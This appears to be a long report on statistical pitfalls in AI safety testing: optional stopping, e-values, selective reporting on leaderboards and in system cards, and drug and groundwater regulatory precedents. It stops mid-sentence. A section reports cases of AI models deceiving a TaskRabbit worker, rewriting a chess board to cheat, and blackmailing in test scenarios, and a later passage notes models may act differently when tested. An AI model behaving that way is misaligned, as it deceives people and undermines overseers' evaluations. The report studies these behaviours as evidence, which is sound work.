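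Repeating a safety test until the model passes depends on luck, so it mostly helps models that are close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and a model gives harmful responses 2% of the time. It has a 0.24% chance of getting through a run of 299 trials without a harmful response, and a 1.2% chance of doing so at least once in five runs. If it gave harmful responses 10% of the time, no realistic number of runs would produce a pass. Leaving a failed test out of the report hides the failure however dangerous the model is.

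If a model's rate of harmful responses is exactly at the 1% limit, a tester who keeps going will always get 299 clean trials in a row eventually, after about 1,900 trials on average. The full record would contain about 19 harmful responses, which accurately reflects the 1% rate, but the published run would contain none.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to repeat a test. A server may crash, or a safe model may fail by chance. To allow for chance failures, a developer can run the test twice more after a failure and accept the model only if it passes both times. For a model at the limit, this raises the chance of a pass from 5% to $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05^2$, or 5.2%. A model at a tenth of the limit passes 88% of the time instead of 74%. The developer has to adopt the rule before it sees the first result.

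### Stopping at the first success

A tester trying to show that a model has a dangerous ability can stop at the first verified success, because a model without the ability never produces one. Stopping at the first pass is unsound for a safety claim, because a hazardous model can pass a safety test by luck, and each repeat gives it another chance to do so.

A claim about how often something happens is also unsound if the tester stops at the first success or leaves out the number of attempts. Suppose a tester tries many prompts and publishes one that got the model to give instructions for a weapon. If that was the only success in a planned ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If it was the only success in 10,000, the upper end is below 0.06%. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell which case applies.

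Even the number of attempts can mislead if the tester stopped at the first success. If the true success rate is 1%, estimating it as one divided by the number of attempts gives 4.7% on average, because searches that happen to succeed early produce very high estimates. A tester can avoid this bias by continuing to the second success and dividing one by the total number of attempts minus one, which gives the true rate on average.

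Optional stopping also increases the rate of false alarms. In the ten-attempt break-in exercise, a tester who calculates a P value after every attempt and raises the alarm as soon as it falls below 0.05 has a false alarm rate of 5.5%, compared with 1.3% for one who waits until the end. If the tester can keep making attempts indefinitely, a significant result is certain eventually, even if the model is exactly at the limit.

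Statisticians have complained about this since the 1940s. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites Francis Anscombe's name for it, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". It also cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted to checking their results for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. The researcher who led a well-known study on "power posing", and later disavowed its conclusion, recalled running about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the effect along the way, which felt at the time like a way to save money.

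### Tests that allow early stopping

Testing frontier models is expensive, so it is unrealistic to tell testers never to look at their results early. Ramdas and colleagues argue that statisticians should give researchers tools that allow early looks, and their tools are based on e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical reforms, describes an e-value as the winnings of a bettor who wagers against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. Large winnings are evidence against the null.

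For a test that counts successes, let $p_0$ be the limit in the null hypothesis and $p_1$ the rate that the tester expects if the null is false. The bettor starts with one unit and stakes everything on each attempt. After $n$ attempts with $s$ successes, the winnings are

$$E_n = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-s}$$

In the break-in exercise, $p_0$ is 10% and $p_1$ is 50%, so each success multiplies the winnings by 5 and each failure multiplies them by 5/9. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 5/9$, which is exactly 1. The bettor therefore expects to end with one unit no matter when the game stops. If the average is one unit and the winnings can't be negative, the chance of reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. More generally, under the null hypothesis,

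$$P\left(E_n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

The tester can check the winnings after every attempt and raise the alarm when they reach 20. Two successes in the first two attempts are enough, as are three in the first six or four in the first nine. A hazardous model with a 50% success rate sets off the alarm within six attempts 67% of the time and within ten attempts 79% of the time. The fixed test detects this model slightly more often, 83% of the time, but always uses ten attempts. A harmless model sets off the alarm within ten attempts 2.5% of the time, and the chance of a false alarm never exceeds 5%, however long the tester continues.

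The same method works for a safety claim about a fixed set of requests. The null hypothesis is that the rate of harmful responses is at least 1%, and the tester bets that it is 0.1%. Each clean trial multiplies the winnings by about 1.009, and each harmful response divides them by ten. A model with no harmful responses passes after 332 trials, slightly more than the 299 in the fixed test. Each harmful response adds about 254 trials to the total, so the tester can continue the test instead of failing the model or starting again. A model with a true rate of 0.1% always passes eventually, after about 445 trials on average. A model with a true rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, because its harmful responses stay in the count.

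This assumes that every trial comes from the same set of requests. Red-teamers usually choose each prompt based on earlier responses, which makes early stopping harder to justify for a safety claim. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) studied auditors who search for a weak spot, meaning a sizeable group of inputs on which a system performs below a set standard. Their method tests two null hypotheses at once, that the system has no weak spot and that the auditor's search will settle on one within a budget of $m$ observations. At most one can be true, so the pair needs no Bonferroni correction.

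The auditor can reject the first null hypothesis, and declare that the system has a weak spot, at any time. But Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the second, and pass the system, before the budget runs out. Until then, the test's chance of correctly passing a system is no higher than alpha, the chance of wrongly passing one. An auditor who keeps adapting might still find a weak spot after a run of good results.

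Passing the audit also proves little if the auditor is weak. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues made a simulated system worse at advanced chemistry questions. An auditor who knew where to look could show this in as few as 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance, such as sampling evenly across subjects, often missed the problem and passed the system. The researchers point out that this result is mathematically correct, since the system did pass that audit, but that readers may mistake it for evidence of robustness. The better auditors needed many more observations before they passed a sound system.

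*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI program that ends a test once the estimate of a model's success rate is precise enough. In nine trial settings with about 2,000 planned attempts each, it cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Stopping for precision is less biased than stopping for a welcome result, but it can end a test before a rare success appears, because a long run of failures quickly gives a narrow interval around zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is. With the five-point precision that Pilditch used, the real interval has to shrink to one percentage point before testing stops. That is sensible for measuring a score, but it can't rule out one dangerous success in every thousand attempts.

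### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The clearest evidence of selection by AI developers comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested several unreleased variants at once and published only the score of the one they chose. They identified ten private variants that Google tested between January and March 2025, and 27 that Meta tested in the same period while preparing to release Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

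The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes how much this matters. It points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. The lower-scoring copy had a margin of error of about 21 points. If 27 identical models each had that margin of error, and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 21 points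 too high on average.

LMArena's better objection is that the advantage doesn't last. People continue to vote after a model's release, and its developer can't select those votes. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in a simulation, which LMArena rejects because they chose the spread of the variants' abilities themselves. They also report the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, so I would not rely on either figure.

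LMArena also argues that a company does nothing wrong by using the site to find its best model, since the public gets a better model. This is reasonable if the company releases the variant that earned the score, but Singh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees it will.

The leaderboard shows that large developers will test many variants and publish one score when the rules allow it. This is only indirect evidence about safety tests, because the leaderboard measures how much people like a model's answers. If a developer ran a safety test on 27 variants in the same way, and all of them were at the limit for one hazard, the chance that at least one would pass would be 75%. A leaderboard collects new votes after release, but a developer's safety report usually gives no second measurement.

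### What developers' safety reports leave out

Outsiders can more easily show that a safety-test report is incomplete than that the developer reported results selectively. For example, a report may lack a pass mark. OpenAI's report on its o3 model described four biology tests, and the model matched or beat human experts on three of them. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to its "high" risk threshold but had not crossed it, without explaining which scores would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and judged the model's chemical and biological abilities acceptable, without comparing its scores with human scores.

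Critics of these reports object that the results don't support the conclusions, not that the companies hid bad results. OpenAI published its worrying scores. But without a pass mark, no published score can count as a failure, so readers are no better protected than if the developer had omitted the failures.

Reported scores may also come from weak elicitation, meaning testing that doesn't bring out a model's full ability. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR, an independent evaluator, had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. On one set of Meta's cyber tests, other researchers raised performance from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow for several attempts. Such gaps can reverse a safety claim, but they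 don't show whether a company tried stronger settings and left out the results or never tried them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) also separates documented problems from feared ones. It cites earlier work on reports that give results only for models with safeguards switched on, which can hide dangerous abilities. It treats the selection of favourable variants as established for general benchmarks but only as a possible future concern for safety tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) says developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, but it doesn't document a case.

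Outsiders can't discover an omitted test by reading a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. Several audits from 2026 therefore examine what the public record contains. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers publish numerical safety results and six compare them across versions, but none had a public way to tie those results to the exact model customers are using. Google's cloud service, for example, offers a model name that always points to the latest stable version, so the model behind the name can change after the tests.

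Audits of system cards can also mistake a change of format for a change of substance. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined what developers disclose about ethical sourcing, including emissions. The cards for four generations of the OLMo models contained no evidence on emissions, so an audit of the cards alone would find no change. The technical reports cited in the cards contained such evidence for the first two generations, but not for the later two. Anyone looking for dropped safety tests would also have to check the documents that the cards cite.

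In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied promises to run tests by collecting every retrievable public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks and tracing 710 commitments across 12 revisions. Language models did the first round of coding, and Zhu then decided about a third of the cases individually. Of the changes that affected what a developer had to do, 64% could not be clearly identified from the developer's own account of the revision, or 30% without counting changes that the developer mentioned only vaguely.

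Three-quarters of the changes to the rules weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to announce 70% of the weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. This difference is consistent with developers preferring to publicise favourable changes, though counts like these can't establish intent. Zhu left system cards out of the study, so the findings show selective announcement of rule changes but provide no direct evidence about missing results.

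### Anecdotes about scheming

People who warn about AI also report selectively. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), an essay by researchers at AISI, criticises the evidence that AI models "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. It compares this evidence with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers presented this as evidence of real language without calculating how often such a combination would occur by chance among thousands of signs. The claims collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right answers.

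Summerfield and colleagues see the same habit in a famous story from OpenAI's GPT-4 system card. The model reportedly tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser, because the model couldn't. OpenAI also didn't publish the prompts, so readers can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

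A count can change the impression an anecdote gives. Researchers reported that two models "often" cheated at chess against a strong computer program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, while DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. The researchers' definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim about o3, and they ask researchers to publish such counts with every striking example, along with control conditions and, where possible, preregistered plans.

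Researchers who study misaligned behaviour have accepted much of this. One, who worked on several of the criticised papers, agreed that claims about how likely a model is to misbehave need control conditions and repeatable measurements. But the researcher defended single examples as proof that a failure is possible, especially in red-teaming, where the aim is to refute a claim such as "the model always follows its specification". Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* also acknowledges that current behavioural research mostly produces existence proofs, which reveal less than the organisation would like about when and why models misbehave.

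The disagreement is therefore narrower than the essay's tone suggests. A verified example of a model blackmailing a fictional employee refutes the claim that the model never would, even if the researchers built the scenario to leave few other options. It doesn't support the claim that models tend to blackmail people. Summerfield and colleagues compare a single example to a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern over many points would show which. With an AI model, researchers can run the same scenario hundreds of times and report how often the model resorts to blackmail.

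### Making omissions visible

The simplest protection against selective reporting is preregistration, publishing the list of tests, the pass marks and the rules for repeats before testing begins. For a safety claim, the list should include a rule that a missing result counts as a failure. The developer then gains nothing by hiding the chemistry test, and the chance of certifying the model despite that one hazard goes back to 5%. For a danger claim, readers can see from the list how many tests to correct for. A developer may still add tests when it learns something new, but it should label them as additions and not use them to replace a test that the model failed.

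Preregistration only works if people notice when the plan changes. The laws in force in California and the European Union don't require developers to list each change to a framework, so Zhu recommends that the law require such a list, not just a general justification of the new version. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy with its revisions, which shows every change in wording but not which changes matter.

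The next protection is a log of every run, including crashed and abandoned ones, which should record the time, model version and settings. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of access controls for AI systems that remember past conversations, illustrates the benefit. Its record of external answers shows eight valid responses that are not in the official run journal. In seven cases, the earliest valid response differed from the one in the journal. The study acknowledges that this leaves a question about selection, which a less complete record would have hidden along with the responses.

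Reports should also state the number of attempts behind each result. McCaslin and colleagues include this in STREAM, a 28-criterion reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under STREAM, a report should state the exact model version, the number of runs, the elicitation methods and which safeguards were active. It should also say which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, whether the developer chose those scores before or after the test, and what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

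In one of their model answers, a developer registers in advance that it will treat a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test as strong evidence that the capability is absent. It will treat a score of 60% or more as only weak evidence that the capability is present, and will run further tests. A threshold like this would have answered the main complaint about the reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

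STREAM grades how well a developer reports its tests, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe. The grade can also miss selective reporting, because most of the criteria apply separately to each test in the report, and a developer loses no points on them for leaving out a failed test. The standard therefore works best alongside a preregistered list of tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a template in which authors explain any field they leave blank, and a developer could likewise explain any test it leaves out.

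A developer that keeps its own log can still edit it, so someone else should hold a copy. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company may test at once, for example to three. Publishing everything is harder for biological tests, where details could help an attacker. For those, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the public report what it has seen.

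An outside body can only record the results it receives. If a developer has the test questions, it can try them privately and register the official run once it knows that the model will pass. The outside body can prevent this by withholding the questions until a run is registered and releasing a new set for each run, so that every attempt leaves a record before anyone knows the result.

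## How regulators of drugs, chemicals and groundwater handle many safety tests

Regulators of medicines and pollution have judged long lists of safety tests for decades and have published many of their statistical rules. For each rule, they have to choose which null hypothesis to start from and whether to correct for the number of tests.

### Rodent cancer studies

Companies usually test whether a new drug causes cancer by giving it to rats and mice for up to two years, which is most of their normal lives. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Statistical Aspects of the Design, Analysis, and Interpretation of Chronic Rodent Carcinogenicity* (2001) describes the standard design of four experiments, on male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice. Each typically has a control group and three dose groups, with at least 50 animals per group, and pathologists examine 30 or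 more tissues. A study costs one to two million dollars and takes at least three years.

The null hypothesis is that the drug is safe, meaning that it causes no tumours. Under an at-least-one rule, the drug counts as positive if any tumour type in any of the four experiments becomes significantly more common as the dose rises. With 30 tissues per experiment, there are at least 120 comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless drug would test positive 99.8% of the time.

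Under a Bonferroni correction, an overall false alarm rate of 10% would require a significance level of 0.00083 for each of the 120 comparisons. FDA statisticians use much looser levels, 0.005 for common tumours and 0.025 for rare ones. They still estimate the overall false alarm rate at about 10%, which they consider appropriate for new drugs.

The looser limits work because many tumour types are too rare to produce many false alarms. A tumour counts as rare if at most 1% of untreated animals develop it. Suppose the rate is 1%, the drug has no effect, and 50 high-dose animals are compared with 50 controls. If no control animal has the tumour, at least five high-dose animals must have it for a one-sided exact test to be significant even at the 0.05 level. The chance of a false alarm from this comparison is about one in 11,000, and the chance of at least one in 120 such comparisons is only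 about 1%. Tests of common tumours come much closer to their nominal error rates, so they need the stricter limit.

The distinction between rare and common tumours goes back to a rule that the statistician Joseph Haseman published in 1983 for comparing the high-dose group with the controls. Haseman tested rare tumours at the 0.05 significance level and common ones at 0.01. The rule gave an overall false alarm rate of 7% to 8% in studies from the US National Toxicology Program, and 10% to 11% in more recent data with higher tumour rates.

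FDA statisticians at first applied Haseman's limits to trend tests, which use all the dose groups and detect effects more easily. This roughly doubled the false alarm rate, so they halved both limits for trend tests. They kept Haseman's original limits for comparisons of two groups, which may be the better test when the effect doesn't rise steadily with the dose. If a company replaces one of its two-year studies with a shorter test that rarely gives false alarms, the limits for trend tests return to 0.05 and 0.01. The FDA varies the limits with the design to keep the overall false alarm rate near 10%.

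Its statisticians used simulations and historical control data to find limits that give this rate. Historical control data are records of tumours in untreated animals from earlier studies, so any positive result from them is a false alarm. The records are useful only if they come from comparable studies, because tumour rates vary with the strain, the laboratory and the pathologist. Reviewers also use them to judge borderline results, and may dismiss a marginal increase in a common tumour as chance if the treated animals' tumour rate lies within the historical range. The FDA warns that this range is usually too wide, because one or two unusual studies can stretch it, and recommends a statistical upper limit instead.

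When a study's two identically treated control groups give different results, a drug may look harmful compared with one and harmless compared with the other. The FDA had no good solution for this. Requiring a significant result against both groups would miss more hazards, while accepting one against either group would produce more false alarms. The FDA advises treating the finding as equivocal unless the comparisons with each group and with the two combined all agree.

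In 2026, the FDA still listed the 2001 guidance as a draft that was "not for implementation", although it describes rules that the agency's own reviewers were using. Later revisions have dealt mainly with which studies a drug needs. FDA's *S1B(R1) Addendum to S1B Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals* (2022) updates the international guideline on that question. The *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* examined whether existing evidence about a drug could predict the outcome and value of a two-year rat study. Regulators from several regions first judged the rat results separately, without seeing the company's prediction. They had a category for equivocal results, partly because a finding could meet the threshold for a trend test but not the one for a comparison of two groups.

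Similar disagreements arise over chemicals. *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate* re-examined 13 rodent studies of the weedkiller. Of 496 evaluations, 41 had a trend-test P value of 0.05 or less, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The analysis gives a probability of 0.001 for so many positive results if glyphosate has no effect, though it describes this figure as the probability that all 41 are false alarms. A simple calculation that treats the evaluations as independent gives about the same figure.

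The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked at tumours in the individual studies and concluded that glyphosate had caused none of them, partly because comparisons of two groups were not significant and tumour rates did not rise steadily with the dose. These are good reasons to doubt a particular finding. But there can still be more doubtful findings than chance would produce, so dismissing each one does not establish that all of them are false. The excess of about 16 positive results, however, does not show which tumours glyphosate caused.

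### Checking the studies that find nothing

Limiting false alarms does not ensure that a study could have detected a real increase in tumours, so when the statisticians find no significant increase, FDA reviewers re-examine the study's design. They check whether enough animals lived long enough to develop late tumours, and whether the doses were high enough to adequately test if the drug causes tumours.

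As a rule of thumb, about half of the 50 animals in each group should still be alive between weeks 80 and 90. Survival strongly affects a test's power. Suppose a drug raises the rate of a rare tumour from 1% in the control group to 10% in the high-dose group. With 50 animals in each group, a test at the 0.05 level detects the increase about 42% of the time. If only 25 animals in each group live long enough to develop the tumour, the test detects it about 8% of the time. For the same reason, the FDA recommends running mouse studies for the full 24 months, although many companies stop at 18 or 21.

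High doses make up for the small number of animals. A few hundred rodents can't reveal a risk of one in 10,000, so companies generally aim for the highest dose the animals can tolerate and use the results to estimate the smaller risks of human doses. An FDA committee reviews the choice of dose, often using data on body weight and deaths. If the high-dose animals grew and survived exactly as well as the controls, the dose may have been too low.

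The survival check gives some evidence that a study with no finding could have detected a difference, which Senn thought such trials lack. However, it doesn't put an upper limit on the risk. In the example, a study with 50 long-lived animals in each group passes the check but still misses the tumour more than half the time.

### Side effects in drug trials

In a drug trial, doctors record every medical problem that patients have, and the company compares the treated and control groups on each one. In *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), the European drug agency, EMEA, called it "counterproductive" to correct for the number of comparisons when a large number of tests is used to flag potential risks. The agency also gave P values little weight for this purpose, because a substantial difference in a serious side effect is worrying whatever its P value.

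Correcting for many tests can make a trial much more likely to miss a real side effect. Suppose a trial tests for 200 side effects, the drug causes one of them, and an uncorrected test at 0.05 would detect it 80% of the time. A Bonferroni correction lowers alpha to 0.00025, and the chance of detecting the side effect falls to 16%. Without the correction, the company has about ten false flags to look into, but reviewers can dismiss many of these using what they know about the drug's pharmacology.

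In *Regulatory Issues with Multiplicity in Drug Approval and Current Controversies*, Benda (2017) writes that regulators want to show the absence of harm, and that failing to prove harm does not prove there is none. Benda works for Germany's drug regulator but was giving personal views. Correcting for multiple tests reduces the number of statistically significant side effects without making the drug safer.

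EFPIA, the drug industry's European trade association, objected in its *Submission of comments on Guideline on multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2017). It argued that false alarms also do damage, because they make a drug's balance of benefits and risks look worse and can threaten its approval. It conceded that strictly limiting the chance of any false alarm can hide real risks, and it asked regulators to let companies control the false discovery rate instead, as many already did.

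The objection is fair, since patients lose a useful drug if false alarms keep it off the market. But controlling the false discovery rate would help least when a drug causes only one of the 200 side effects tested. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit for that side effect is then usually close to Bonferroni's, so the test still misses it most of the time. With 20 real side effects of the same strength, the procedure would detect each about a third of the time, which is better than 16% but well below 80%.

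The FDA's statisticians avoid much of this argument by not relying on statistical significance. Levin and Soukup (2024), in *Statistical Considerations for Premarketing Risk Assessment*, advise companies to avoid P values for the null hypothesis that a drug causes no extra harm. In their example, 6 of 500 patients on a drug and 2 of 500 controls have a stroke during a one-year trial. The P value is 0.28, so the difference is not statistically significant. But strokes are three times as common with the drug, and the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.6 to 14.8. In absolute terms, the trial can't rule out about two extra strokes a year for every 100 patients. Levin and Soukup want companies to report what the data rule out, and to consider before the trial whether it will be large enough to rule out anything useful.

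They also show how much the conclusion can depend on the analysis. One analysis of three trials of the drug roxadustat pooled the trials and counted only deaths that occurred while patients were taking their assigned treatment. In that analysis, 10.7% of the 1,940 patients on roxadustat died, compared with 12.0% of the 1,940 on an older treatment. Another analysis kept the trials separate and followed patients to the end. There were 413 deaths with roxadustat and 369 with the older treatment, and the death rate was 1.17 times as high with roxadustat (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.35). Patients who stop taking a drug are often the ones it suits least, so leaving out what happens to them afterwards can hide harm. Correcting for multiple tests would make the problem worse, because it would weaken the evidence from the sounder analysis and leave the reassuring one unchanged.

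Both agencies apply their rules on multiple testing to some safety outcomes. If a company plans a formal test of a safety outcome to support a claim on the drug's label, the EMEA generally treats that test like a test of whether the drug works. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) likewise applies its rules to planned hypothesis tests of safety outcomes, but it doesn't cover unplanned searches for side effects.

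### Trials that must succeed on every measure

The FDA's 2022 guidance mainly concerns whether drugs work. The null hypothesis is that a drug has no benefit, so wrongly rejecting it puts a useless drug on the market. As with the filter tested against 20 kinds of attack, this error falsely reassures people, so correcting for multiple tests protects the public.

Whether the company has to correct for multiple tests depends on what counts as success. A treatment for burns might close wounds faster or reduce scarring, and either benefit could be enough for approval. That gives the company two chances to succeed by luck, so the FDA requires a correction. With ten independent measures and a 2.5% chance of a false success on each, a useless drug would have a 22% chance of succeeding on at least one.

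A migraine drug, by contrast, may have to increase both the share of patients who are free of pain two hours after treatment and the share who are free of whichever other symptom bothers them most, such as nausea. Because the drug must succeed on both, the FDA requires no correction of alpha, as Berger's proof justifies. The European agency has the same rule and gives Alzheimer's treatments as an example.

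The requirement makes it harder for a good drug to succeed. If a trial has 80% power for each of two independent measures, it has only 64% power for both. The FDA suggests enlarging the trial until it has about 90% power for each. Some people have proposed loosening alpha from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07 to compensate. The FDA rejects this. A drug that relieves pain well and does nothing for nausea needs only one false success, and at an alpha of 0.07 its chance of one rises from 2.5% to 3.5%. (Half of each two-sided alpha applies to results in the drug's favour.)

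Drug approval combines these formal tests with a much less formal judgement of safety. According to Benda, the company has to show in a confirmatory test that the drug works, then describe its side effects in a large enough group of patients. Regulators then make a "best guess" about whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The company has to prove the benefit at a fixed significance level, but it usually doesn't have to prove that each possible harm is below a limit.

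### Groundwater around waste sites

Operators of hazardous-waste landfills in the United States have to monitor nearby groundwater. The EPA's 2009 Unified Guidance explains how to analyse the results. Monitoring has up to three stages, and the null hypothesis changes between the second and the third.

Groundwater monitoring usually begins with detection monitoring, in which the operator compares water from wells downhill of the waste with background samples, often from wells uphill. The EPA presumes that the site is not leaking. If any substance in any well is significantly above background, the operator moves to compliance monitoring, which compares the wells with fixed standards such as the legal limits for drinking water. The null hypothesis still favours the operator, since it is that concentrations are at or below the standard. If a substance significantly exceeds its standard, the operator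 has to clean up the site. From then on, the null hypothesis is that the water is contaminated, and the operator has to show that concentrations are significantly below the standard. The EPA inferred these hypotheses from the wording of the regulations and ordinary statistical principles, because the regulations don't state them explicitly.

Suppose that in the detection stage, a landfill tests ten substances in each of its 20 wells twice a year, for a total of 400 tests. At an alpha of 0.01 per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 98% if the tests are independent. The guidance is therefore based on a site-wide false alarm rate across all wells and substances. If the limit is 10% a year, each test can have a false alarm rate of about 0.00026, or one in 3,800.

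A limit that strict would miss real leaks. If a leak raises one substance in one well by four standard deviations, a single test with a false-positive rate of 0.00026 detects it 70% of the time. The EPA recommends retesting. The operator can test each first sample at a false-positive rate of about 0.016 and raise the alarm only if a fresh sample from the same well also exceeds the limit. Two independent false positives occur together with probability 0.00026, so the site stays within its allowed rate of false alarms, but the chance of detecting the leak rises to 94%. Retesting requires six or seven extra samples a year.

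American law also requires a false alarm rate (alpha) of at least 0.01 when an operator uses a standard test to compare an individual well with background or with a fixed limit. The EPA introduced this floor because lowering alpha makes a test with the same number of samples more likely to miss contamination. The floor doesn't apply to prediction limits, which use background data to set an upper bound for new samples, so operators of large sites can combine prediction limits with retesting to stay within the false alarm budget.

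Suppose the groundwater standard for a substance is 5 micrograms per litre. An operator takes eight independent samples from a well, and their standard deviation is 1.5. At an alpha of 0.05, their average must be above about 6.0 to show that the well exceeds the standard, and below about 4.0 to show that it meets it. An average of 4.2 would pass in compliance monitoring, where the test is for evidence that the well exceeds the standard, but not in a clean-up, where the operator must show that the well meets it, because the 95% upper confidence limit is 5.2. With 16 samples and the same average and standard deviation, the limit would fall to 4.9 and the well would pass.

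Any average between 4.0 and 6.0 leaves the well's status unchanged. This prevents a site from moving in and out of clean-up because of small random changes. It also gives the operator a reason to collect more data once the null hypothesis has changed, because extra samples, which previously could only help to prove a violation, now help to prove that the water is clean.

To finish the clean-up, the operator has to show that every relevant substance is below its standard. Because every test must pass, each can use the full alpha, but the operator of a clean site may need many more samples to pass them all.

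### How the rules compare

| Case | Null hypothesis | Correction for the number of tests | Main guard against a wrong all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodent cancer studies | The drug causes no tumours | Yes, to about 10% overall | A check on doses and survival |
| Flags for side effects | The drug causes no extra harm | No | Uncorrected flags and confidence intervals |
| Trials with several required benefits | The drug lacks at least one benefit | No | Full alpha on each test, never a looser one |
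| Groundwater, detection stage | The site is not leaking | Yes, across the whole site | Retesting, and a minimum alpha for some tests |
| Groundwater, clean-up stage | The water is contaminated | No, because every substance must pass | The burden of proof is on the operator |

When a single alarm has large consequences, regulators limit the overall risk of a false alarm across all the tests. A positive result for one tumour type can mark a drug as a possible carcinogen, and an alarm at one well can move a landfill into a more demanding testing programme. A flag for a side effect only starts a closer look, so European regulators accept many false flags. All these cases involve many tests, so the number of tests doesn't explain the difference.

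When regulators correct for multiple testing, they also guard against missed hazards. The FDA examines the design of negative studies, and the EPA asks for retesting and sets a minimum significance level (alpha). An AI developer that copied only the correction would lack these safeguards.

The burden of proof shifts for two different reasons. In groundwater monitoring, the null hypothesis changes after a well significantly exceeds its standard. A regulator can also start a site at a later stage if the information available when it writes the permit justifies it. In drug trials, the company has to prove the benefit from the start, even without an earlier bad result, because it is asking for permission to sell the drug. The rodent rules don't shift the burden. A study with poor survival loses its value as evidence of safety, but the null hypothesis is still that the drug causes no tumours.

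### Where the comparison with AI fails

These precedents depend on conditions that AI testing often lacks. The FDA could set its limits at 0.005 and 0.025 because it had records of many untreated animals, from which it could measure how often a rule raised a false alarm. AI developers have no comparable set of models known to be harmless and as capable as the newest one. They can run their tests on older models, but those are usually weaker and will set off fewer alarms, so a false alarm rate measured on them may be too low. Groundwater operators can avoid many of the false alarms caused by natural differences between wells by comparing each well with its own earlier samples, but a new AI model has no earlier results to compare with.

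AI tests also provide fewer independent observations. Fifty rats in a tumour study are 50 nearly independent observations, but 50 prompts written from five templates may provide far fewer. Large human trials would be better, but they are slow. A drug is still the same molecule when a three-year rodent study ends, whereas developers have already replaced the leading mid-2025 models that Hong and colleagues' trial measured.

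An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a rat can't change its tumour rate in response to being studied. This undermines the FDA's method of checking negative studies when applied to AI. Reviewers can count how many animals were alive in week 80, but they have no equally direct way to see whether a model performed as well as it could. They can check the parts of the test that the developer controls, such as prompts, tools and token limits, and run the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. The closest counterpart to a maximum tolerated dose is to remove the safeguards and try harder to elicit the ability than most users would, as AISI does in its cyber tests.

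Finally, people who want to misuse a model will search for the inputs that the tests missed, whereas the path of contaminated water doesn't depend on where the monitoring wells are.

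## Which error matters more, and whether to correct at all

European drug regulators don't correct for multiple tests when they screen for side effects, because they would rather investigate false flags than overlook a real harm. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar argument about studies of harmful uplift. It has two premises and a conclusion:

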